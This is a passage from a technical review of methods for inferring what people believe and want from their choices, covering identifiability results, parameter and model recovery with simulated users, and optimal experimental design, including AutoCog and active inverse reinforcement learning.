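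Precision is the easiest part to recover. If her answers for two slightly different tilts rarely overlap, she must see tilts in that range precisely, whatever her prior and loss function are.

The prior and the loss function both affect her *bias*, the average difference between her answers and the true tilt. For squared error, the bias is approximately

$$\text{bias}(\theta)=\frac{1}{J(\theta)}\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\log q(\theta)+\frac{d}{d\theta}\frac{1}{J(\theta)}.$$

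The first term pulls her answers towards the tilts she expects, and the second pushes them away from the tilts she sees most precisely. So if we know she minimises squared error, we can work out her prior from her biases and precision. For most other powers $p$ of the error, the second term is multiplied by $(p+2)/4$, and a different prior can cancel this change.

Suppose a user judges the tilt of lines, and her precision is four times as high for vertical lines as for diagonal ones. If she expects all tilts equally and minimises squared error, she will show the same biases as someone who expects vertical lines four times as often as diagonal ones and minimises the sixth power of the error. With answers from only one low noise level, we cannot tell these two people apart.

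We can usually detect a wrong loss function by testing the person at a second noise level. The formula is an approximation, and the exact biases differ from it by small amounts that depend on the prior and the loss function. At one noise level, we can hide the effect of a wrong loss function by adjusting the prior slightly. But the same adjustment usually fails at another noise level, assuming the person's prior stays the same. Experimenters can change the noise by showing the line for less time, and they don't need to know how much the noise changes.

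#### An exception for judgements of time

Hahn and colleagues prove that a randomly generated model has zero probability of being one of the exceptions. But they generate the prior and the precision independently, whereas people may see most precisely what they encounter most often. And one of the exceptions is a standard model of how people judge durations.

Suppose a user judges how long a page took to load. According to *Weber's law*, her errors grow in proportion to the duration, so the noise has a constant variance $\sigma^2$ on a logarithmic scale. Let her prior for the logarithm of the duration be normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. After a noisy measurement $m$, her revised belief about the logarithm is also normal. Its mean and variance are

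$$\frac{\tau^2m+\sigma^2\mu}{\sigma^2+\tau^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

To minimise her expected absolute error, she reports the median duration, which is the exponential of this mean. To minimise her expected squared error, she reports the average duration, which adds half the variance to the exponent:

$$\frac{\tau^2m+\sigma^2\mu}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\sigma^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}=\frac{\tau^2m+\sigma^2\left(\mu+\tau^2/2\right)}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

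She would give the same answer if she minimised absolute error and her prior had mean $\mu+\tau^2/2$. The shift in the prior doesn't depend on $\sigma$, so the two models predict the same answers at every noise level. With $\tau=0.5$, a user who expects a typical wait of 10 seconds and minimises squared error gives the same answers as one who expects 11.3 seconds and minimises absolute error.

Hahn and colleagues suggest changing what people expect. In a simulation of a timing task, they replaced the single-peaked prior with a two-peaked one and could then recover the loss function from answers at four noise levels. This would work with real people only if they learned the new pattern and kept the same loss function.

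#### Reanalysis of human data

Hahn and colleagues tested these predictions on existing data from an experiment in which people saw a pattern for between 20 milliseconds and one second, then reproduced its tilt. The estimates of precision from the five viewing times agreed closely. People saw horizontal and vertical patterns most precisely, which matched separate measurements of how well people can tell similar tilts apart.

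With 2,000 answers from a single viewing time, the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood, a measure of fit. With the same number of answers from two very different viewing times, the difference could exceed 20. High powers such as $p=8$ fit all 9,936 answers best. Under $p=8$, doubling an error multiplies the loss by 256, compared with 4 under the squared error that many researchers assume. The estimated prior was nearly flat, as were the frequencies of the tilts in the experiment.

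In a second dataset, people reproduced time intervals at one noise level. Models with different loss functions fitted almost equally well. Hahn and colleagues then simulated the same task with four noise levels, and the loss function remained unidentifiable, as we would expect from the calculation for loading times.

### Why the two results are compatible

In Acerbi and colleagues' trade-off, the penalty for an error can depend on what is true. For example, missing a message can carry a larger penalty than checking for one that isn't there. Hahn and colleagues' theorem excludes this because it assumes that the penalty depends only on the size of the error. It also restricts the likelihood to one type of noise.

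Without the restriction on the loss, extra noise levels would not help. We could multiply the prior by any positive function of $s$ and divide the loss by the same function, and their product would stay the same for any likelihood. The expectant and worried models of the phone user therefore predict the same behaviour in a quiet room and on a noisy train.

We could distinguish the expectant model from the worried model by changing her expectations. Suppose we tell her there is a 50 percent chance of a message, and she believes us. Her behaviour stays the same in the expectant model, but in the worried model she now checks even when the sound is up to four times as likely to be background noise as a message.

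So Hahn and colleagues' result is more useful for judgements such as the tilt of a line, where errors of the same size may matter equally, than for decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Many of the decisions an assistant would help with are of the second kind.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

Even if we know what someone wants and that her beliefs about her present surroundings are accurate, we may not be able to predict what she will do when her surroundings change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that meets their assumptions.

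The proofs assume that the agent makes the decision with the best expected outcome according to its *world model*, an account of what causes what, including causes that an observer cannot see. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its familiar environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and how well things turned out, on a scale from 0 to 1.

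Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients' blood pressure also affects whether they recover. The table shows what happens to 100 patients on each treatment. Both the system and the observer know these results.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure, recovered | 20 | 40 |
| Good blood pressure, did not recover | 20 | 0 |
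| Poor blood pressure, recovered | 20 | 20 |
| Poor blood pressure, did not recover | 40 | 40 |

Now suppose that all the patients start taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The system has this information, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Treatment B looks better, because it worked for all 40 patients who already had good blood pressure, while treatment A worked for only half of them. But the other 60 patients may differ from these 40 in unrecorded ways, and the data don't show how they would respond once their blood pressure improved.

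Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both fit the table exactly. In the first, treatment A would cure none of the 60 patients after the change and treatment B would cure 40 of them. In the second, treatment A would cure all 60 and treatment B none.

| Recoveries per 100 patients after the change | Treatment A | Treatment B | The system's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20 + 0 = 20 | 40 + 40 = 80 | B |
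| Second world model | 20 + 60 = 80 | 40 + 0 = 40 | A |

The observer cannot tell which model the system has, so both choices remain possible.

#### Bounds on what the agent will do

The data still put limits on what the system can believe. Write $P_d(z)$ for the share of patients on treatment $d$ who already have good blood pressure, and $P_d(z,\text{recovered})$ for the share who have good blood pressure and recover. After the change, the share who the system thinks will recover must lie between

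$$P_d(z,\text{recovered}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_d(z,\text{recovered})+1-P_d(z).$$

The lower limit assumes that none of the other patients would recover, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would. This gives recovery rates of 20 to 80 percent for treatment A and 40 to 100 percent for treatment B. The system may therefore believe that B is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better.

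The observer can rule out a treatment only if its upper limit is below the other's lower limit. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients already had good blood pressure, and treatment A worked for 30 of them and treatment B for 80. The limits would be 30 to 40 percent for A and 80 to 90 percent for B, so the system would certainly not choose A. Predictions are safer when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

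Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds are as tight as possible. For any treatment that the bounds don't rule out, some world model fits the data and makes that treatment the best choice. Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the bounds, provided the agent is grounded in all of them. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

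Bounds can also be proved under somewhat weaker assumptions. In one calculation, B's advantage lies between −40 and +80 points if the system's beliefs about the familiar environment are correct, and between −55 and +88 if they may be slightly wrong. The range widens similarly if the system wants something that usually, but not always, accompanies recovery. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's real goal relates to recovery, the range covers every possible value.

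Some beliefs remain almost completely hidden. Suppose we want to know whether the system thinks a patient would have fared differently as a member of another social group. If 70 percent of patients in the first group recover, the system may believe that belonging to the other group would have lowered their recovery rate by up to 70 points, raised it by up to 30, or made no difference. Bellot and colleagues show that no record of the system's behaviour in the familiar environment can narrow this range.

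Knowing more about what causes what can help with the choice of treatment. If no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, the patients who already had good blood pressure reliably show how the rest would respond. Half of all patients would then recover on treatment A and all of them on treatment B, so a system that believed there was no such factor would choose B. But the observer would need other evidence that the system believes this, because both world models in the example contain a hidden factor and fit the same records.

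## Tests on simulated users whose true model is known

A proof can show that a question could be answered with unlimited data, but a designer may have only a few hundred choices from each user. To find out whether those are enough, researchers simulate users with a program that makes choices according to a known model, apply their method to the choices, and compare the result with that model. They cannot check a method this way on people, because nobody knows a person's true model.

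### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A flexible enough model can fit any behaviour, yet researchers often judge a user model by its fit. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe an extreme case, a model with one parameter for every choice, set to whatever the person chose. It fits perfectly but predicts nothing about a new situation. Roberts and Pashler (2000) argued in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* that a fit supports a theory only if we know which plausible results the theory could not have fitted.

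A model can even fit data from another model better than data it generated itself. Wilson and Collins simulated two learners that saw one of three pictures on each turn and had to press the right button. The first learner used the pictures and the second ignored them. A model of the first learner gave a higher average probability to the second learner's choices than to the first's. The second learner chose less randomly, so even the wrong model could predict its choices well.

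### Models that fit but cannot produce the behaviour

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin distinguish two tests in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*. In the first, we compare models by how probable they make the observed choices, but this can only identify the best model on our list. In the second, we simulate new choices from each fitted model and can reject any model that doesn't produce the behaviour we want to explain, however well it fits.

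Suppose a reader opens a news app every day for 15 days, meets a paywall on day 16 and never opens it again. A model that predicts she will do what she did the day before is right on 28 of the 29 days after the first, so its best-fitting chance of repetition is 97 percent. But if we start the model on day 1 and let it run, the share of simulated readers who open the app falls only from 68 percent on day 15 to 67 percent on day 16. The model doesn't include the paywall, so it cannot produce the sudden stop.

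Palminteri and colleagues found the same failure in a simulated learning task. One of two symbols paid off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds swapped after 15 turns. The simulated user learned gradually from its rewards, with some noise. The researchers fitted two simpler models, neither of them the true one. The first repeated its last choice with a fixed probability, and the second tended to stay after a win and switch after a loss. The repetition model fitted better, although it ignores rewards and could not reproduce the change of preference after the swap. Wilson and Collins point out that when such a model fits better, its rival must be missing something important.

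Simulation can also settle questions about real people. In one experiment that Palminteri and colleagues describe, people saw between 2 and 16 images and judged which of two categories the sequence came from. One model, in which errors arise when people pick an answer, predicts that choices will be equally variable for short and long sequences. A second model, in which errors arise while people combine the evidence, predicts that variability will grow with length. Variability did grow with length, which ruled out the first model. The second model is consistent with this result, but a later experiment could still find an effect that it cannot produce.

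Whether a model passes depends on which effect we check. In another simulation by Palminteri and colleagues, a basic learning model reproduced the change of preference but not how strongly each choice depended on the one before. A model based on recent choices fitted better overall but missed the change of preference. The researchers also surveyed about 300 studies from leading journals and found that up to 82 percent of those that used computational models reported no simulations of them.

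### Parameter recovery

Before interpreting a fitted parameter, we should check that the method can find it when the model is true. Wilson and Collins describe the procedure:

1. Choose parameter values in the range expected for real users.
2. Simulate users with these values on the same tasks, with the same number of choices.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices, exactly as for real data.
4. Compare the estimates with the true values, and repeat with many other values.

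Researchers usually summarise the result as a correlation between true and estimated values. This correlation can be perfect even when every estimate is twice the true value, so Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the values as well. They also advise checking whether estimates of different parameters correlate with one another when the true values do not, which would mean that the fitting procedure is offsetting changes in one parameter with changes in another.

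One test simulated a user who chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, learns their values from experience and follows the softmax rule. Fitting the model to these choices recovered its parameters well when the noise level $\sigma$ was between about 0.1 and 1 (a win is worth 1), and less well outside that range. A user with almost no noise picks the better machine nearly every time, whether $\sigma$ is 0.01 or 0.02, so it is hard to tell those values apart. The choices of a very noisy user contain little information about any of the parameters.

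### Model recovery

Model recovery applies the same idea to a list of rival models. We simulate users from each model, fit every model to every simulated user, and record which model scores best. The results form a *confusion matrix*. For example, we might simulate 100 readers from a model in which they pick a news feed out of habit, and 100 from a model in which they learn which feed has better articles.

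| True model | Habit model wins | Learning model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 95 | 5 |
| Learning | 60 | 40 |

The method seems excellent at recognising habit and poor at recognising learning. But with a real reader we know which model won and want to know which is true, so we have to read down the columns. The habit model wins 155 times in total, and it is the true model in 95 of those cases, or 61 percent. The learning model wins only 45 times but is true in 40 of them, or 89 percent. In general, Bayes' rule gives

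$$P(A \text{ true} \mid A \text{ wins})=\frac{P(A \text{ wins} \mid A \text{ true})\,P(A \text{ true})}{\sum_M P(A \text{ wins} \mid M \text{ true})\,P(M \text{ true})},$$

where the sum runs over all models on the list. The percentages above assume that both models are equally likely beforehand. If 90 percent of readers choose by habit, a win for the habit model is right 93 percent of the time and a win for the learning model only 47 percent.

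Wilson and Collins found an even larger contrast among five models of the slot-machine task. The method always recognised users who pressed buttons at random, but when it selected the random model, it was right only 54 percent of the time. It recognised users simulated with the most complex model just 30 percent of the time, but when it selected that model, it was right 97 percent of the time. The method often selects simple models when choices are noisy because its scoring rule penalises extra parameters. With 1,000 choices, each additional parameter has to make the data about 32 times as probable to offset the penalty. The models were much easier to tell apart when Wilson and Collins simulated less noisy users.

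*Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease*, a study of memory across eye movements, raises an objection to this test. We can always generate the same data with a simple process or a needlessly complicated one. A good method will choose the simple model both times, so it will seem to fail when the complicated process generated the data, even though it chose the best explanation. The objection is fair if we only want to describe the data, but an assistant needs to know what the user wants, and the complicated process may be the one that describes that.

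### Recovery with data from ordinary use

Experimenters can choose tasks that reveal the parameters they care about, but an app's designers usually have to work with whatever situations their users meet. In *How Suitable Is Your Naturalistic Dataset for Theory-based User Modeling?*, Putkonen, Nioche and colleagues (2022) tested whether data from such situations could reveal attitudes to risk. They had records from 510 players of the mobile game *Blade Runner: Rogue* and used the 452 that were complete. On each turn, a player picks an attack and a target. Each combination is a gamble between a normal hit and a rarer, more damaging critical hit.

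For each player, Putkonen and colleagues simulated 100 users with known parameters who faced the same gambles, then tried to recover those parameters. They did not use the player's own choices. To pass, the true and recovered values of every parameter had to have a correlation of at least 0.7. Under *expected utility theory*, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, the gambles of only 31 players passed, 6 percent of the original 510. No player's gambles passed under *prospect theory*, in which people also distort the probabilities.

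To find out why, they repeated the test with artificial gambles. The table gives the correlations for prospect theory.

| Simulated gambles | Attitude to risk | Noise | Distortion of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, varied | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 9, varied | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 400, chance of the larger reward always 15–16% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 400, rewards nearly constant | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

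The third row has plenty of choices but not enough variety. In this version of prospect theory, a person treats a probability $p$ as

$$w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, she treats a 15 percent chance as 25 percent and a 90 percent chance as 72 percent. A player who only sees chances near 15 percent might take more gambles because she overestimates small chances or because she likes risk. We would have to see her respond to other probabilities to tell which. The game's critical hits had a similarly narrow range of probabilities, and many people played only a few rounds.

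The test also helps explain why a model fits badly. When modelled with expected utility theory, some of the 31 players seemed to choose almost at random. The test showed that their gambles could have revealed a consistent attitude to risk, so Putkonen and colleagues concluded that the poor fit had another cause, such as the choice of model.

### Better priors or better tasks

When data are uninformative, researchers may use priors, as Beck and Chang did for student models. Samuel Gershman proposed fitting the model to an earlier group of people and using the spread of the resulting estimates as the prior for the next group. Spektor and Kellen tested this in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models* (2018), using simulated users who made 100 choices between uncertain rewards. They built the priors from the records of 166 real people.

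The priors improved recovery in some cases and worsened it in others. Spektor and Kellen had expected two difficulties. The earlier estimates came from the same uninformative kind of task, so their errors carried over into the priors. The priors also restricted each parameter separately, while the ambiguity came from parameters that could change together and leave behaviour almost the same. In a model of gambling choices, they then tried a version that accounted for these joint changes, but it did not reliably improve recovery either.

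Better tasks did help. Spektor and Kellen measured how much of the variation in the estimates the true values explained.

| Task | Learning rate | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 choices between two options | 83% | 52% |
| 200 choices between two options | 91% | 62% |
| 100 choices among four options | 88% | 61% |
| 100 choices, also showing what unchosen options would have paid | 90% | 64% |

Showing the unchosen rewards worked about as well as doubling the number of choices. But even after 2,000 choices, the range of plausible noise levels still covered a third of all possible values on average. A designer who needs an exact noise level may therefore need a different kind of task.

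### Recovering beliefs and wants together

The umbrella example showed that a false belief can lead to the same behaviour as a different want. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu and colleagues (2018) tried to recover both the beliefs and the wants of a simulated animal. It could look for food in two boxes whose changing colours gave unreliable hints about whether food was inside. It chose nearly optimally given its beliefs, but some of those beliefs were wrong. For example, food appeared in the first box with a probability of 15 percent per time step and disappeared with a probability of 5 percent, but the animal believed these probabilities were 20 and 10 percent. It valued food at 1, opening a box at −0.3 and each move at −0.2.

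Wu and colleagues assumed they knew the structure of the task and which colours and rewards the simulated animal had seen. From 5,000 time steps, they approximately recovered its beliefs and costs. The fitted animal was too optimistic about finding food, but a higher estimated cost of opening boxes offset this. When they simulated an animal with the estimated values, it opened boxes and moved about as often as the original. The remaining error was a small version of the umbrella problem, and they expected more data to reduce it.

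Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extended inverse rational control to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. Their simulated user saw a firefly flash briefly and had to steer to where it had been, judging its own movement from a moving pattern on the ground. They closely recovered the simulated user's parameters from 500 attempts. Others have since applied the method to living subjects.

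A more recent test was less successful. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated users who chose among options with uncertain outcomes. Helzner could recover how closely the users followed their own expected rewards, and the 90 percent interval for this quantity contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations. But Helzner could barely separate the users' beliefs from their wants. With a realistic number of choices, adding gambles with stated odds narrowed the intervals for wants by less than 1 percent. In principle, such gambles should reveal wants, because beliefs don't affect the choices between them.

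The results probably differ from those of Wu and colleagues because Helzner's method assumes less. Wu and colleagues had a detailed model of how the animal's beliefs change after every colour and every opened box, so the timing of its actions was informative. Helzner's simulated users made separate choices, and the model constrained their beliefs much less.

Helzner's intervals also passed a *calibration* test, which checks whether intervals contain the true value at the stated rate. Intervals can pass this test even when the data are uninformative. If a user's estimate of the chance of rain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, an interval from 5 to 95 percent will contain it 90 percent of the time, even if we never observe the user.

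### Learning a simulated user's biases

These methods recover unknown parameters of a known planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A method that assumes noisy rationality cannot determine whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

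Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of user moving through grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some users planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also chose with some randomness. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how each user planned, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. They scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward an optimal plan based on it would earn, as a percentage of the maximum.

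| Planner used to infer rewards | All 12 users | Optimal user | Noisily optimal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes noisy optimality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network that learns the planner | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Near-exact calculation that assumes optimal choice | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was small compared with the accuracy lost by using a network instead of an exact calculation. That holds for the optimal user, where the loss was 11 percentage points. Averaged over all 12 users, the learned planner did better than the exact calculation, because the latter failed badly on some noisy users.

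They also tried to learn the planner and the rewards together, without knowing any rewards in advance. This worked fairly well when they first trained the network to imitate an optimal user, with average scores of 85 to 86 percent. Without that first step, one version predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal user's moves after the walls had changed, more than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were worth only 2.6 percent of the maximum. The exact calculation inferred the best rewards but predicted only 25.7 percent of the same user's moves, partly because several moves were often equally good. A designer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked almost useless rewards.

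Knowing a bias can also make rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational user stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer cannot tell which she prefers. An optimistic user risks the hole to reach the larger one. The observer must know she is optimistic, because a rational user would take that risk only for a much larger reward.

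### Users who match none of the models

Successful recovery shows that a method works if the true model is among the candidates. For example, *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 between true and recovered parameters, and its method identified the true model perfectly in simulations. This is strong evidence that, if people learn social roles in one of the ways the candidate models describe, the method can identify which one, but it is no evidence that people do learn in one of those ways. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a "best-case scenario" because the processes in a real mind are probably more complex than any model.

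A stronger test simulates users from a plausible model that is not on the list. We fit the listed models, then check how wrong the best-fitting one is about the quantity we need and whether simulating behaviour from it would reveal the error. For example, Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who learned gradually and fitted a model that treats learning as all-or-nothing.

Small omissions or wrong assumptions in a model can make its estimates less accurate. Wilson and Collins simulated users who learned about slot machines but also preferred the one on the left. A model without this preference recovered their learning rates and noise levels much less accurately than a model that included it. Spektor and Kellen found that accuracy fell dramatically when simulated users initially expected an average reward of 0.5 but the fitted model assumed they expected 0, or the reverse.

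The test can also show how to make a task safer. Suppose "news" is worth 0.5 more than "video" to a reader, but she also adds 0.5 to whichever button is on the left. If "news" is always on the left, she presses it 73 percent of the time, and a model that ignores position infers a difference of 1. If we move "news" to the right, the model still predicts 73 percent, but she presses it only half the time. Ordinary parameter recovery would miss this error because its simulated users don't favour either side. If the app had instead placed the buttons at random, she would have pressed "news" 62 percent of the time, and the same model would have inferred a difference of 0.47, close to the true 0.5.

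## Experiments designed so that rival models predict different choices

Moving a button to the other side of the screen can expose a wrong user model, but someone has to think of that test, and researchers usually choose experiments by intuition and custom. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2023) argues that intuition is a poor guide when models are complicated. Psychologists have sometimes run many experiments before realising that those experiments could not distinguish the models they were comparing. We can avoid this by computing in advance how much each possible experiment would reveal.

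### Choosing the most informative test

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the rival models and give each a starting probability.
2. For every test we could run, compute how likely each response is under each model.
3. Pick the test with the highest expected information about which model is true.
4. Run it, observe the response and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
5. Repeat until one model is probable enough or no available test would separate those that remain.

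To measure information, we need a measure of uncertainty. The *entropy* $H$ of a set of probabilities is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. If $P(m)$ is the current probability of model $m$, and $p(y \mid m,d)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ in test $d$, the expected information is

$$I(d)=H\Big(\sum_m P(m)\,p(y \mid m,d)\Big)-\sum_m P(m)\,H\big(p(y \mid m,d)\big).$$

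The first term is our uncertainty about the response before the test. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true model, because users choose with some randomness. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is true.

The button and page models from the earlier example each start with a probability of one half. Both predict that the reader presses "news" with probability 0.73, so watching her use the present layout gives no information about which model is right. If the "news" button is changed to open the video page, the button model still predicts 0.73, but the page model predicts 0.31. The average of these predictions is 0.52, which has an entropy of 0.999 bits. Their separate entropies are 0.840 and 0.893 bits, which average 0.867. The test gives the difference, about 0.13 bits per visit.

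The table compares this with other tests, assuming that the reader knows about each change.

| Test | Button model | Page model | Information per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the app as it is | 73% | 73% | 0 bits |
| Make pressing "news" cost an extra 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 0 bits |
| "News" opens the video page | 73% | 31% | 0.13 bits |
| The two buttons swap pages | 73% | 7% | 0.37 bits |

The procedure would choose the swap, which is almost three times as informative as the original change. The typical odds in favour of the true model reach about 90 to 1 after three to five visits with the swap, compared with 12 visits with the original change.

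The test where rival models' predictions are furthest apart isn't always the most informative. *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* reproduces an example from Cavagnaro and colleagues, in which people memorise a list of words and try to recall them after a delay. Suppose that the chance of recalling a word after $t$ seconds is $(t+1)^{-1/2}$ under one theory and halves every three seconds under the other. Both predict 50 percent after three seconds, so a test at that delay couldn't distinguish them. The gap is widest at about 14 seconds, when the predictions are 26 and 4 percent. But the best delay is about 24 seconds, when they are 20 and 0.4 percent, because recalling a word after that long is 51 times as likely under the first theory as under the second.

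#### Models with unknown parameters

Most models have unknown parameters, so we compute a model's prediction by averaging over the parameters' plausible values, as *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds* (2021) explains. Suppose that in the page model, the news page is worth either 1 or 2 to the reader, with equal probability. After the "news" button is redirected, the page model's average prediction is 42 percent instead of 31, and the information per visit falls from 0.13 to 0.07 bits.

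Poorly chosen starting probabilities can therefore lead us to a poor test. *Knowing what to know* found that adaptive testing still estimated parameters better than other sequential methods when the starting assumptions were wrong. That result is about estimating the parameters of one model, not choosing between models.

The two tasks are related, though. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (Liu, Maini and Baker, 2025) suggests taking several sets of parameter values that fit the existing data equally well and designing an experiment to separate them, as if they were rival models. In one of its examples, a population of cells that divide quickly and sometimes die can show the same growth as a population of cells that divide more slowly and never die, but the two respond differently when the experimenter reduces their nutrients. The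 button and page models are also rivals of this kind, since they differ only in the values of their rewards.

#### A test with human participants

Valentin and colleagues applied the procedure to choices between slot machines. They had three models of how people balance trying new machines against sticking with good ones. The models' predictions were too complicated to calculate exactly, so the researchers simulated choices from the models and trained neural networks to estimate the information. The computer could vary how often each machine paid out.

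*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* reports that optimised payout rates generally left less uncertainty about which model matched each participant than commonly used rates did. Among people who did the optimised task, the three models were the best match for 37, 45 and 18 percent. A designer who gave everyone the model that matched the most people would therefore be wrong about more than half of them.

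### Writing new theories as well as new tests

The procedure described so far can only choose among models that someone has already listed. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that also writes new models. It uses a large language model to propose theories and experiments, recruits people online to take part, and revises its theories based on the results.

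In AutoCog's experiments, participants see two fictitious products and choose the one they think is better. Several experts have rated each product, and the participant sees how accurate each expert is. AutoCog can vary the number of experts, their accuracies, the rating scale and the pairs of products. The researchers fixed everything else, including a limit of 100 choices per person and the absence of feedback after each choice.

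Each theory consists of a description in words and a short Python program. The program takes the ratings, the previous choices and some parameters, and returns the probability of choosing each product. AutoCog starts with two established theories. Three such theories appear in the study:

- *Take-the-best* follows the most accurate expert who prefers one product to the other.
- *Tallying* counts how many experts favour each product.
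- *Weighted additive* adds up the ratings after multiplying each by the expert's accuracy.

In every cycle, each of AutoCog's two current theories has an AI agent arguing for it. Each agent proposes an experiment in which its theory should do better, along with a way to score the result. AutoCog simulates both theories on that experiment and checks for a statistically clear difference with 25 participants. This rule is simpler than maximising expected information. If no proposal passes after several attempts, AutoCog runs the last one anyway. After the experiment, it rewrites or replaces the weaker theory, testing each candidate against the results of all experiments so far.

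In one run on simulated choices, AutoCog made pairs of products for which take-the-best and tallying predicted opposite choices. The simulated users' choices fell between the two predictions, so AutoCog inferred that they took account of both the number of experts and their accuracy. It proposed the weighted additive rule, which had generated the choices. In other simulations it recovered most rules within five cycles, but two unusual ones took up to 20, and noisy choices made its theories less accurate.

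#### How well the theories predicted people

The first run with people used yes-or-no ratings and 250 participants in ten experiments. The best surviving theory raises each expert's accuracy to a power before using it as a weight. Suppose experts with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 disagree, and only the first prefers product A. With a power of 1, product B wins by 2.1 to 0.9, as under the weighted additive rule. With a power of 10, A wins by 0.35 to 0.14, as under take-the-best. A power of 0 gives tallying. Changing the power therefore lets the theory represent people who follow any of the three established theories.

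This theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by about 10 percentage points on the ten experiments AutoCog had used to develop it. On an older study by other researchers, which AutoCog had not used, the typical error almost doubled to 19 points. This was still lower than the error of the weighted additive rule (23 points) and of each of the other two rivals (28 points).

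The second run used a longer rating scale, and its two final theories had equal errors. In the first theory, each extra point on a rating matters less as the rating rises. In the second, people only notice whether a rating passes some threshold. Jagadish and colleagues chose the first because it predicted nearly even choices for only 20 percent of the product pairs, while the second did so for 54 percent.

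The researchers then tested the chosen theory on new participants, after publishing their predictions. In one type of question, product A had ratings of 1 and 4 from two experts, while B had 0 and 5. If extra points matter less at higher ratings, the step from 0 to 1 should outweigh the step from 4 to 5, so people should prefer A. In questions of this type, people chose the product with the low-end advantage 58 percent of the time. The theory also predicted that the same difference between products would affect choices less when all the ratings were higher. Choices shifted by 2.9 percentage points in the predicted direction, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.3 to 6.1.

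In questions designed to separate the new theory from the three established ones, people's choices matched the new theory more often, by 26 to 36 percentage points. But the study left the equally accurate threshold theory out of this comparison. That theory can also explain a preference for 1 and 4 over 0 and 5, if more people have a threshold of 1 than a threshold of 5. The results are good evidence against the established theories in this task, but an experiment is still needed to separate the new theory from the threshold theory.

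### Choosing environments that reveal what someone wants

AutoCog chooses between theories of how people decide. When we already know how a person decides, *active inverse reinforcement learning* can similarly pick the situations in which their actions will reveal most about their reward function. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the situations are whole environments that differ in where actions lead.

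An environment reveals some changes to the rewards and hides others. For example, the original app hid the change that turns the button model into the page model, and the redesign revealed it. Write $v$ for any such change, $F_P$ for a matrix that measures how strongly behaviour in environment $P$ responds to it, and $F_{\text{total}}$ for the sum of these matrices over all the observations so far. The method computes

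$$g(P)=\max_v \frac{v^\top F_P\,v}{v^\top F_{\text{total}}\,v}$$

and watches the person next in the environment with the highest value. This is the environment that could add most to what the earlier ones revealed. Since the matrices depend on the unknown rewards, the method first visits every environment in turn to get a rough estimate.

Villin and colleagues prove a limit on how far a plan based on the inferred rewards can fall short in any available environment. After the first phase, this limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments doesn't affect that rate, but the first phase takes longer when there are more of them. The proof assumes softmax choice with a known noise level, and rewards that are a weighted sum of known features.

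For a new environment, the guarantee includes an extra error that further observation cannot remove, because some changes to the rewards cannot be detected in any of the available environments. For example, if every button leads to a page, observation cannot show whether the user enjoys the pages or enjoys pressing the buttons.

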